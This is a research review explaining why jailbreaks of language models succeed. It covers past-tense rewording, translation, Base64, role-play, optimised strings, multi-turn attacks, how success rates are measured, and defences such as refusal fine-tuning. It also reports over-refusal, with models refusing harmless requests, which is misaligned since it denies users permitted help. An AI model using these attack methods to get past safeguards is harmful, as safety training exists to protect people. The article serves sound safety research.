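# Why jailbreaks work: gaps in safety training, flaws in learned concepts, and capabilities that refusals leave in place

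## Jailbreaks, refusals and the distributions they are measured against

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a text, called the prompt, and write a continuation. A model will normally refuse a direct request for help with a violent crime, but it will sometimes answer if the user rewords the request, translates it or puts it inside a story. Jailbreaks have circulated on social media since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and newer models remain vulnerable to them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight freely downloadable models a set of harmful requests, first worded plainly and then reworked with eleven known attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

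Researchers variously attribute the success of jailbreaks to the examples used in safety training, to what the model learned from those examples, or to the training having left the underlying knowledge in place.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer cuts off a passage at some point and the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The mix of text used at this stage is the pretraining distribution. It includes encyclopedias, forums, program code, crime reporting and plenty of abusive text, and a model that predicts all of it well has learned much of what it contains.

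Safety training comes later and uses far less data, with less variety. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they ask people which of two answers is better and reward the model for answers like the ones people prefer. Some developers add adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on those inputs.

A model that tends to refuse a request may still be able to answer it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with their wording unchanged, to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, 100 times each. A second model, acting as judge, counted at least one of the hundred replies as a real answer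 for half of the requests. They describe the pattern as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The figure is rough, since some replies were incoherent or off the subject and the study had no human labels to check the judge against.

Removing a model's refusals also shows the gap between ability and tendency. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) included Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral further trained to undo its safety training, in their tests. It often gave high-quality harmful answers.

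### Out-of-distribution, but for which stage?

Papers on jailbreaks often describe inputs as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data of some training stage, without saying which stage, and this can make their claims look contradictory. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe past-tense and translated requests as "in-distribution exploits" and, a few pages later, as lying outside the training distribution. Both descriptions are correct, because these requests are ordinary natural language but unlike the limited set of examples used in adversarial training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had already named both stages. They used the term "mismatched generalisation" for inputs that fall outside the safety-training data but inside the pretraining corpus.

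The table takes a single harmful request, left unspecified, and puts it in five forms.

| Form of the request | Common in pretraining? | Common in safety training? | Natural as language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| English, past tense | Yes, in histories and news | Probably not, for harmful requests | Yes |
| A rarely used language | Present, but thin | Probably not | Yes |
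| An encoding that turns text into a run of letters and digits | Present in code and web pages | Probably not | No, though it decodes into natural language |
| Plain English plus a machine-found string of odd characters | The request yes, the string no | No, unless the developer trained against such strings | No |

Only the last row, and perhaps part of the third, is out-of-distribution for pretraining. Everything below the first row is out-of-distribution for safety training. The encoding and the odd string are unusual relative to natural language, but the past tense is not. A claim that jailbreaks work because they are out-of-distribution could therefore mean any of three things, each of which calls for a different fix.

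The safety-training column rests mostly on inference. For the encoding known as Base64, Wei and colleagues wrote only that safety training "likely" contains no such inputs; they had no access to the data and could not count. The column also changes from model to model. The developers of R2D2, a research model, used adversarial training against machine-found strings, so for R2D2 those strings are familiar ground. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, nevertheless got harmful answers out of it on 98% of 100 requests within 20 past-tense rewordings each. (R2D2 was not a strong refuser to begin with: direct requests succeeded 23% of the time.)

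The pretraining column also matters, because a model has to understand a request before it can answer it. Maple and colleagues found that encoding attacks were among the weakest in their benchmark, and they suggest this is because some models may fail to decode the prompt. A harmless reply from a model that could not decode the prompt is not evidence of good safety training.

### The competing explanations

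A coverage gap is a kind of input that the model understands from pretraining but that rarely or never appeared in safety training. On this account, the model learned to refuse the kinds of input its developers trained it to refuse, and the attack uses a kind they overlooked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this idea, arguing that abilities learned from broad data carry over to new inputs, while safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in that data. Peláez-González and colleagues add an intermediate case, where safety training did cover a kind of input but with too few examples for the refusals to survive small changes to it.

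At each layer, a model encodes the input as a long vector of numbers, called a hidden representation, and researchers can search these vectors for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A concept flaw inside the model can take two forms. In the first, the jailbreak changes the request so that the model no longer represents it as harmful. In the second, the model still represents the harm but does not refuse. Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal mainly at different positions in the prompt, and that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers, and hypothesises that some successful attacks exploit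 this divergence.

The remaining explanation is that refusal training makes harmful output less likely but leaves the underlying capability in place. The model still has the harmful content, or the skill to produce it, that it learned from ordinary text. This explains why jailbreaks are possible, but not which inputs will work.

Each explanation leads one to expect different results from the experiments that researchers can actually run.

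| Explanation | Adding training examples of the attack | Transfer to other models | Internal signal of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Closes the form in the examples, leaves other uncovered forms open | Likely, where developers left out the same forms | No firm prediction |
| Concept flaw: harm not recognised | Helps widely only if training corrects the concept; otherwise the model may learn a surface cue | Likely, where models learned similar concepts from similar text | Weak or missing under attack, clear for the plain request |
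| Concept flaw: harm recognised, refusal not triggered | Training that ties the harm signal to refusal should also help with forms absent from the examples | Depends on whether the link breaks the same way in each model | Still present under attack, with a weak refusal signal |
| Capability left in place | Lowers the probability of a harmful answer; other inputs or more tries can still reach it | The capability will be shared; the input that reaches it need not be | No prediction |

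The coverage-gap explanation is about training data, so it supports no firm prediction about the harm signal. A model might have learned a sound concept of harm in pretraining but never learned to refuse in Zulu, for example, or its concept of harm might be unreliable in Zulu. Either would count as a coverage gap.

The explanations can be true together for the same reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two guesses about why putting a request in the past tense works better than putting it in the future tense, which they also tried. The refusal data may contain more harmful requests in the future tense or about hypothetical events, or the model may treat questions about the past as more benign, as it would a question about history. The first is a coverage gap and the second a concept flaw, and the gap could well have caused the flaw. Neither would matter if the model had not learned the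 answer in pretraining. For any given attack, the dispute is over which of the three a developer would have to fix to stop it.

### The main kinds of attack

Rewording attacks make the same request in a different tense, language, encoding or choice of words. Role-play attacks put the request inside a story or assign the model a character to play. Attacks with optimised strings use a search program that keeps adjusting a run of characters next to the request until the model complies. The best known of these programs is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Hu and colleagues class its strings as model-specific, meaning that they exploit one model's peculiarities, whereas data-specific prompts exploit patterns in language that many models share. The last kind of attack submits many random variations of the same request until one gets through. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced one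 such method, found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the requests.

Role-play does not fit neatly into the coverage explanation, because fiction is a common kind of input. Wei and colleagues attribute attacks like it to competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a prompt can set one against the other. On that account, the model would probably recognise the harm, but this would not trigger a refusal. Role-play is also one of the stronger current attacks. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, averaged over the models, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small perturbations of the text.

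### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a response that a judge rates as harmful. Every part of this definition can affect the rate, and the judge can affect it most.

Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the response contained no stock refusal phrase. But a model can fail to refuse without providing what was asked for. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages such as Scots Gaelic and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase matching, the highest of the eight attacks in the study, but only 2.7% when a judge model read the content, the lowest of the eight. Of 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models tested, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

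That is an extreme case, but the direction is typical. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that phrase matching overrated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 responses to jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o mini, from which the compilers had removed every refusal. Human raters labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

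A judge model is a language model with instructions for scoring. It receives the original request and the response and returns a verdict. StrongREJECT, the scheme by Souly and colleagues, has the judge decide whether the response is a refusal and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

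where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no substance. Souly and colleagues used the scheme to argue that jailbreaks tend to make the model less capable as well as more compliant, a finding that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) contests for the most advanced models.

Judge models disagree with people and with one another. Mu compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failures as successes on the larger test set, and StrongREJECT came second overall. Judges also can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction scored zero on all three models when a specially trained classifier judged it, and 37.3% when judged with the StrongREJECT instructions.

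In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how a judge's errors affect the reported rate of harmful responses when each request gets one response. If a share α of the responses is harmful, and the judge catches a fraction t of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, the reported rate will on average be tα + f(1 − α). Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates on a human-labelled set: it missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those values, the formula gives at least 37.9% even if no response is harmful, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals. The rise in the reported rate from baseline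 to attack is more reliable than either rate alone, though it could also be off if the judge errs more on strange-looking responses.

Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one method was rated more effective than its rival after being allowed 392 responses per request, while the rival was allowed one. For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 57% success with one attempt and 88% with twenty, but the 88% falls to 65% with a different judge model. Real attempts are not independent and requests differ in difficulty, so the formula won't fit exactly.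 Researchers also disagree about how success grows with the number of random variations. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the clean power law reported in earlier work on the Best-of-N method.

Repeating a plain request can get an answer without any jailbreak, which makes it harder to show how much a jailbreak adds. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2, sampled 50 responses to each with a setting that makes the output highly variable, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 0.88. But some of the 160 requests were not harmful (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), so part of the 0.83 comes from good answers to harmless questions. A careful experiment keeps only pairs in which the model refuses the plain request and answers the attacked version. When *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak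 Attacks* (2026) applied that filter to about 10,000 attack samples, 378 pairs remained for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

### Over-refusal

Attack success rate does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero and be useless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured both attack success and over-refusal after fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed in varying proportions with ordinary conversation. Before fine-tuning, the past-tense attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and the model refused 3% of a set of harmless requests on similar topics. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, attack success fell to 24% and over-refusal rose to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

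Models can also learn to refuse prompts because they look like jailbreaks. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests in plain words. These systems may have recognised the attacks, in which case they might also refuse harmless questions written in the same format. Alternatively, they may have failed to understand the prompts, or the judge may have failed to understand the replies. The benchmark's data do not show which explanation is correct.

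## Requests in forms that safety training did not cover

The coverage explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who called it mismatched generalisation. A model's ability to follow instructions extends to an unusual kind of input, but its refusals don't. Their main example was Base64. Large models learn to read this encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but if every refusal example was in plain language, safety training didn't teach them to refuse harmful requests in Base64.

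Jailbreaks can also exploit competing objectives, where a prompt turns one trained goal against another. Role-play is one way to do this. Other attacks ask for a reply that opens agreeably, or impose style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Once the model has followed the harmless-looking instruction, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. This differs from a coverage gap because it could happen even with a form of request that the developers had trained on heavily. It also differs from a concept flaw because the model may represent the harm correctly, and this may push it towards refusing, but another trained goal has a stronger effect.

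Wei and colleagues checked that the instructions were causing GPT-4 to answer. The share of requests it answered fell from 22% to 6% when they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and from 25% to zero when they reversed the style rules.

### Testing the two mechanisms

The study tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Half of the 32 curated requests were the harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other half were adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to elicit harmful responses from its models. Developers had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have been most likely to refuse these requests.

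GPT-4 wrote the 317 requests in the held-out set. Wei and colleagues kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused, and did not look at these requests until they had collected the responses. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, without grading the answers for quality.

On the curated set, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unchanged requests and Claude answered none. The strongest attack got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and a close variant got Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On the held-out set, the researchers ran only their three best methods. At least one of these worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

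These figures are weaker evidence for a coverage gap than they seem, because the strongest attacks combined Base64 with instructions that exploit competing objectives, and Base64 alone did much less. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests and Claude none, about the same as in the control. When they also asked for the answer in Base64, the counts rose to about 11 and 12. They infer that a model's partly written answer affects whether it goes on to refuse, so an unfamiliar form of output can matter as well as an unfamiliar form of input.

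The best support for mismatched generalisation came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models. It answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, because it could not reliably read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered about a third of the requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so its refusals were better in general but did not reliably extend to Base64, which it had become able to read.

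Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for instance, will miss a harmful request encoded in it. They also expected the number of usable attacks to grow as models became able to process more kinds of input.

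Newer models cope better with odd inputs. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost almost no accuracy on four of five benchmarks under nearly all of the 28 jailbreaks. But the same ability could help a model recognise what an encoded request means, so the gap between what models can understand and what their safety training covers won't necessarily widen.

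### A change of tense or language

Developers might reasonably have overlooked Base64 because it is an unusual way to make a request, but overlooking the past tense is harder to excuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword their 100 requests in each tense. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one answer GPT-4 judged harmful, with up to 20 rewordings per request.

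| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single past-tense rewording worked for most requests to GPT-4o. Future-tense rewordings worked less often than past-tense ones on every model but still more often than direct requests, so any change of tense seems to help.

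The attack failed more often on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is probably because such requests contain more telltale words that remain after rewording. If they are right, many refusals depended on specific words in the request.

They also compared their attack with strings that a search program had found using Vicuna, an older open model. According to the stricter of the two models they used as judges, these strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. They took this as a sign that developers patch known attacks but leave their models vulnerable to new ones, though strings found using Vicuna may just work poorly on GPT-4o.

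The weakness to past-tense requests proved easy to fix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests about subjects it had not seen in fine-tuning. With the right proportion of these examples in the training data, the attack never succeeded on the test requests, but the model over-refused, as described earlier.

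Languages with little text on the web look like a similar gap. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies which found that refusals often failed in these languages, and that translation attacks worked better the less text there was. Most later models have done better. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a multilingual attack that succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to five newer models. Broomfield and colleagues' own tests in Welsh and Tamil had more mixed results. Two Gemini 1.5 models gave no harmful answers in either language, while GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers was 24% in Welsh, 8% in Tamil and 10% in English.

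Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusals tend to carry over to other languages but not to the past tense, even though translating a request into Welsh changes every word and putting it in the past tense changes only a few. A simple version of the coverage explanation, in which refusals fail when the wording differs too much from the training examples, does not easily account for this. Developers may have added refusals in many languages. Or a model may represent a request in much the same way in any language, so that a refusal learned in English also applies in Welsh, while the past tense turns the request into a different kind of question.

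### Related questions and longer conversations

Encodings, tenses and translations all start from a particular harmful request and disguise it. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond to ordinary, undisguised questions on the same subject. They describe the space of prompts as nested regions. The safety-training data lie in the middle, usually within the pretraining distribution, which lies within the set of all meaningful text. Meaningless strings lie outside that set. Most attacks come from the outer regions, but theirs was meant to stay within the pretraining distribution and near the safety data.

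The ReG-QA method produced about 1,000 related questions for each of 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark. One model writes harmful answers, and another writes questions that would lead to them, without being instructed to get round a refusal. The comparison set contains 1,000 plain paraphrases of each original question.

GPT-4o refused all 100 originals, and answered only three of them when the researchers sent each one 100 times. At least one paraphrase drew a harmful reply for 67 of the 100 subjects, and at least one related question did for 89. High figures are not surprising with 1,000 tries per subject. On average, 36 of the 1,000 related questions per subject drew harmful replies, compared with 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases, so GPT-4o handled more than 96% of the related questions safely.

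GPT-3.5 showed a different pattern. It answered 29 of the original questions outright, and paraphrases worked on it more often than related questions did (264 times in 1,000, against 123). Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training included the benchmark's questions. If so, refusals would be strongest for wordings used in training, and a near-zero success rate for direct requests from a public benchmark would be much less reassuring.

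The researchers also measured how close each question was to its original, using a model that represents sentences with similar meanings as nearby vectors. The success rate fell as the questions got closer to the originals, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo it was still near 80% at a similarity of 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. One weakness is that the judge assessed each reply against the new question, so a reply could count as harmful without answering the original. Some of the new questions also contain details from a harmful answer that were not in the original question.

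The way the questions were produced also shows a small coverage gap. GPT-4o refused all the originals but would write questions to fit harmful answers. Training it not to answer a question had not taught it to avoid writing the question from the answer.

Ren and colleagues extended the idea of natural prompts to conversations. Their method, ActorBreaker, starts from people, books or organisations connected with a harmful subject and approaches the subject over up to five questions, most of which look harmless. They made up to three such conversations for each request and had GPT-4o judge the results. The method succeeded on an average of 77.7% of requests across six models, compared with 49.3% for the best earlier multi-turn method they tested. On o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, it succeeded on 60%, while no other attack in the comparison exceeded 14%. Conversations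 written in advance and not adjusted to the target's replies still succeeded 72.7% of the time on the five models where they tried this.

They attribute the result to gaps in the safety data, which consist mainly of single questions with single answers. But a conversation of this kind also spreads the harm over several questions, and a model might be right to answer each of the early ones. Even after training on many such conversations, a developer would still have to decide at which turn the model should stop answering.

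*Automating Deception* (2025) tested requests on several models with and without an earlier conversation. For illegal activities, the success rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 0.7% without the history to 33.5% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 0.2% even with the history. For offensive content, the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply, so multi-turn requests don't expose a gap in every model or for every kind of harm.

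### Holding the meaning fixed

To isolate the effect of a request's form, one has to change the form and keep the meaning. Broomfield and colleagues base a definition on transformations that do this, such as translation or splitting a text over several turns. Each transformation links every input to another with the same meaning and harmfulness. A system is safe with respect to that link if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to the other. Structural safety generalisation means being safe in this sense across a whole class of such links. The definition excludes attacks based on competing objectives, since the added instructions can change what a prompt means.

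For text, they wrote 4,136 harmful instructions and put each into six versions, which asked for output in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, over either one turn or several. Average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for one turn and 24.1% for several, but the two approaches often succeeded on different instructions. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn.

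Images produced larger differences. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful responses to 3% of requests written as text, 72% when the same words appeared in one image, and 30% when they were split across several images. These rates are inflated because any response that scored above zero in any run counted as a success, but the gaps between forms are far too wide for this to explain them.

Broomfield and colleagues then tried a defence that also tests the coverage explanation. Before answering, the model restates the input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the restated version, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original. On the two strongest image attacks against GPT-4o, this defence cut their success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%.

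GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, so it must have understood most of the harmful inputs and been able to refuse their content. The unfamiliar form kept it from refusing what it understood. A coverage gap would produce this result, but so would a failure to register the harm until the model saw the request in plain words. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about the model's internal signals of harm.

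Models can also fail by refusing harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of a set of harmless requests presented in the same unusual image formats, apparently because it had come to treat the format itself as suspicious.

### The same attacks on newer models

Many of the forms that Wei and colleagues used in 2023 now rarely work against the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 7,826 harmful requests, each in six fixed disguises, including Base64, a character cipher, split-up words and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models called the response harmful. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). In the 2023 tests, Claude v1.3 answered more than a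 third of requests when both question and answer were in Base64, though successes were counted much less strictly then.

So the more capable models were less vulnerable to encoded requests, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that greater ability would make such attacks succeed more often. This doesn't refute the argument for parity, since Anthropic may have extended its safety training to match the models' abilities. Franco saw only the text the service returned and could not tell whether the models themselves or separate filters were responsible for the resistance.

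Attacks that kept rewriting the request in natural language did better. In one method, an attacking model tried many rewordings, guided by the replies, and succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, worked on 3.0% and 0.4%. Franco later added Claude Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewording worked on 7.6% of requests. He had switched to a different attacking model by then, which may explain some of the increase, but a new release can evidently be less resistant than the one before it.

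These persuasive prompts are in ordinary English, and safety training probably contained similar ones. Each framing that works could still be called a gap in that training, but a lack of examples is a less convincing explanation when the kind of prompt is common.

Recent evidence on long conversations is limited. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the opening message. The sample is far too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that the jailbreaks depended on the number of turns.

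*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested past-tense requests on three image generators and again found them more effective than future-tense requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because the abstract gives a success rate of 100% for one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, while a table in the paper gives 65.9%. The attack also strengthened the historical framing after each refusal, so it did more than change the tense.

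### What a repair proves

The fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most direct evidence for a coverage gap. Training on examples of refusals to harmful past-tense requests taught the model to refuse such requests, including ones that were not among the examples. But a model could do this without having learned a general rule about harm. It might have learned only to refuse questions about how people once did something when the subject is suspicious. When refusals made up a larger share of the training data, the model had plainly learned something cruder as well, since it also began refusing harmless requests on similar subjects. The published results for the fine-tuned models cover only the present and past tense, so they don't show how the models would have handled the future tense or a cipher.

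Claude v1.3 is an earlier case of the same problem. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the curated requests against GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request placed in that same role-play. But the training had not covered every form of attack, and one that broke up the sensitive words in a request succeeded 59% of the time.

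A series of repairs like this may be needed because there are many forms and each requires its own examples, as the coverage explanation holds. Or the model may never have learned a general rule to refuse harmful requests in any form, so each repair only adds a special case. Both could be true, because narrow examples could be why the model never learned the rule. But the two explanations differ in what developers should expect from more data. If training on varied forms teaches the rule, then after enough of them the model should also refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. If it doesn't, developers will have to keep adding examples for each new form.

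*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* adds that techniques a model resists one at a time may work in combination. Something similar happened with Claude v1.3 in 2023. Asking for an agreeable opening never worked, style rules against refusing worked on 16% of requests, and Base64 worked on 38%, but the three together worked on 66%. A developer who fixed each form separately would still have to deal with the far more numerous combinations.

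The coverage explanation can also become circular, since any successful prompt can be described afterwards as a form that training missed. To test it, researchers need either the safety-training data or a measure of distance from those data that they fix in advance. Addepalli and colleagues' similarity score is a step in that direction, though they measured distance from the benchmark question rather than from known training examples.

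A better experiment would keep the number of refusal examples constant, vary how many forms they come in, and test the model on harmful and harmless requests in a form left out of training. If adding forms made attacks in the left-out form succeed less often, without making the model refuse more harmless requests, that would mean the model was learning the rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a similar comparison in ordinary safety testing, with evaluators reporting the gap between success rates for known and novel attacks. Two training methods try to produce the general rule directly. Distributional adversarial training draws on a wider range of natural text, and consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to different versions of a request.

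Ren and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment when they tried to protect Llama 3 8B from ActorBreaker. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,680 multi-turn safety examples, with a refusal placed where the harm first appeared, reduced this to 32%. The training seems to have filled a coverage gap, but they did not report ordinary fine-tuning on single-turn examples, so it is unclear how much the multi-turn form contributed.

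They did make that comparison for another method, circuit breaking, which trains on the model's hidden representations. Training on single-turn examples alone cut the success rate to 28%, and training with multi-turn examples cut it to 16.5%. Multi-turn examples therefore helped, but most of the improvement came without them, so a model could become much safer in a form that its safety training did not cover.

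## Searching natural text and exploiting one model's behaviour

A developer who collects refusal examples for one form of request at a time can only cover forms that somebody has thought of. Hu and colleagues propose sampling from natural language as a whole to find prompts that would plausibly come before harmful text. They argue that this addresses weaknesses many models share, whereas earlier adversarial training mostly addressed weaknesses specific to one model.

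### Prompts that come before harmful text

Let q(x, y) be the probability that natural language contains the prompt x followed by the response y, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Hu and colleagues keep only the pairs with harmful responses:

q̃(x, y) = q(x, y | h(y) = 1)

Adding this up over all responses gives q̃(x), the chance that a harmful passage picked at random from everything people have written was preceded by x. A data-specific prompt is one for which this chance is high.

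The corresponding quantity for a particular model θ, leaving aside a scaling constant, is

p̃_θ(x) = Σ p_θ(x, y), summed over all harmful responses y

Different models learn from much the same text, so for a data-specific prompt we should expect q̃(x) ≈ p̃_θ1(x) ≈ p̃_θ2(x), and likewise for other models. The prompt should therefore work on many of them. For a model-specific prompt, q̃(x) < p̃_θ1(x) and p̃_θ1(x) ≫ p̃_θ2(x). Such a prompt would seldom be paired with harmful text in natural language, but one model pairs them.

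A question about how people used to commit some crime is a good candidate for a data-specific prompt, since histories and news reports often contain such questions followed by answers. GCG strings are the standard example of model-specific prompts, since no author would write one before a harmful passage.

The definition fits some of the other examples less well. By the rules of probability,

q̃(x) = q(x) × q(h = 1 | x) / q(h = 1)

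so the value depends on how common the prompt is as well as on how often harm follows it. Hu and colleagues also describe data-specific prompts as ones "likely to elicit a harmful response", which concerns only how often harm follows. The two descriptions can disagree. A bare request for a story is so common that it might score fairly high even though harm rarely follows. A harmful request in Zulu would score low because there is so little Zulu on the web, yet a harmful answer might be its most natural continuation. Translated requests are one of the two weaknesses that motivate the paper, and the formula would not clearly count them as data-specific.

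Nobody can compute q̃(x) directly, so Hu and colleagues use transfer between models as evidence. They found prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. Their sampled prompts transferred much more often than GCG strings or the random variations of Best-of-N. But two of the five models were retrained versions of Llama 3 8B, so success on those could reflect quirks of Llama rather than patterns in language.

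The paper is also inconsistent about random variation. Its definitions list Best-of-N with GCG as a model-specific attack, but its review of earlier work calls the same method "model-unspecific". Both labels are defensible. The program that scrambles letters and changes capitals uses no information about the model, but the variation that eventually succeeds may work on few other models. The definitions apply to individual prompts, and one method can produce prompts of both kinds.

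### How likely a jailbreak is as text

In an earlier proposal, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) consider only how likely a jailbreak is to occur in ordinary text, not the response it produces. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, allows any prompt whose perplexity stays below a threshold.

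Perplexity measures how surprising a text is. Boreiko and colleagues estimate it by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a corpus of a trillion tokens. For a prompt made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the basic formula is

perplexity = [P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

A sentence of familiar word pairs gets a low value, and a string of odd characters gets a very high one. The estimate comes from counts rather than a neural network, so it does not depend on which model is under attack, and researchers can look up which pairs made a prompt improbable.

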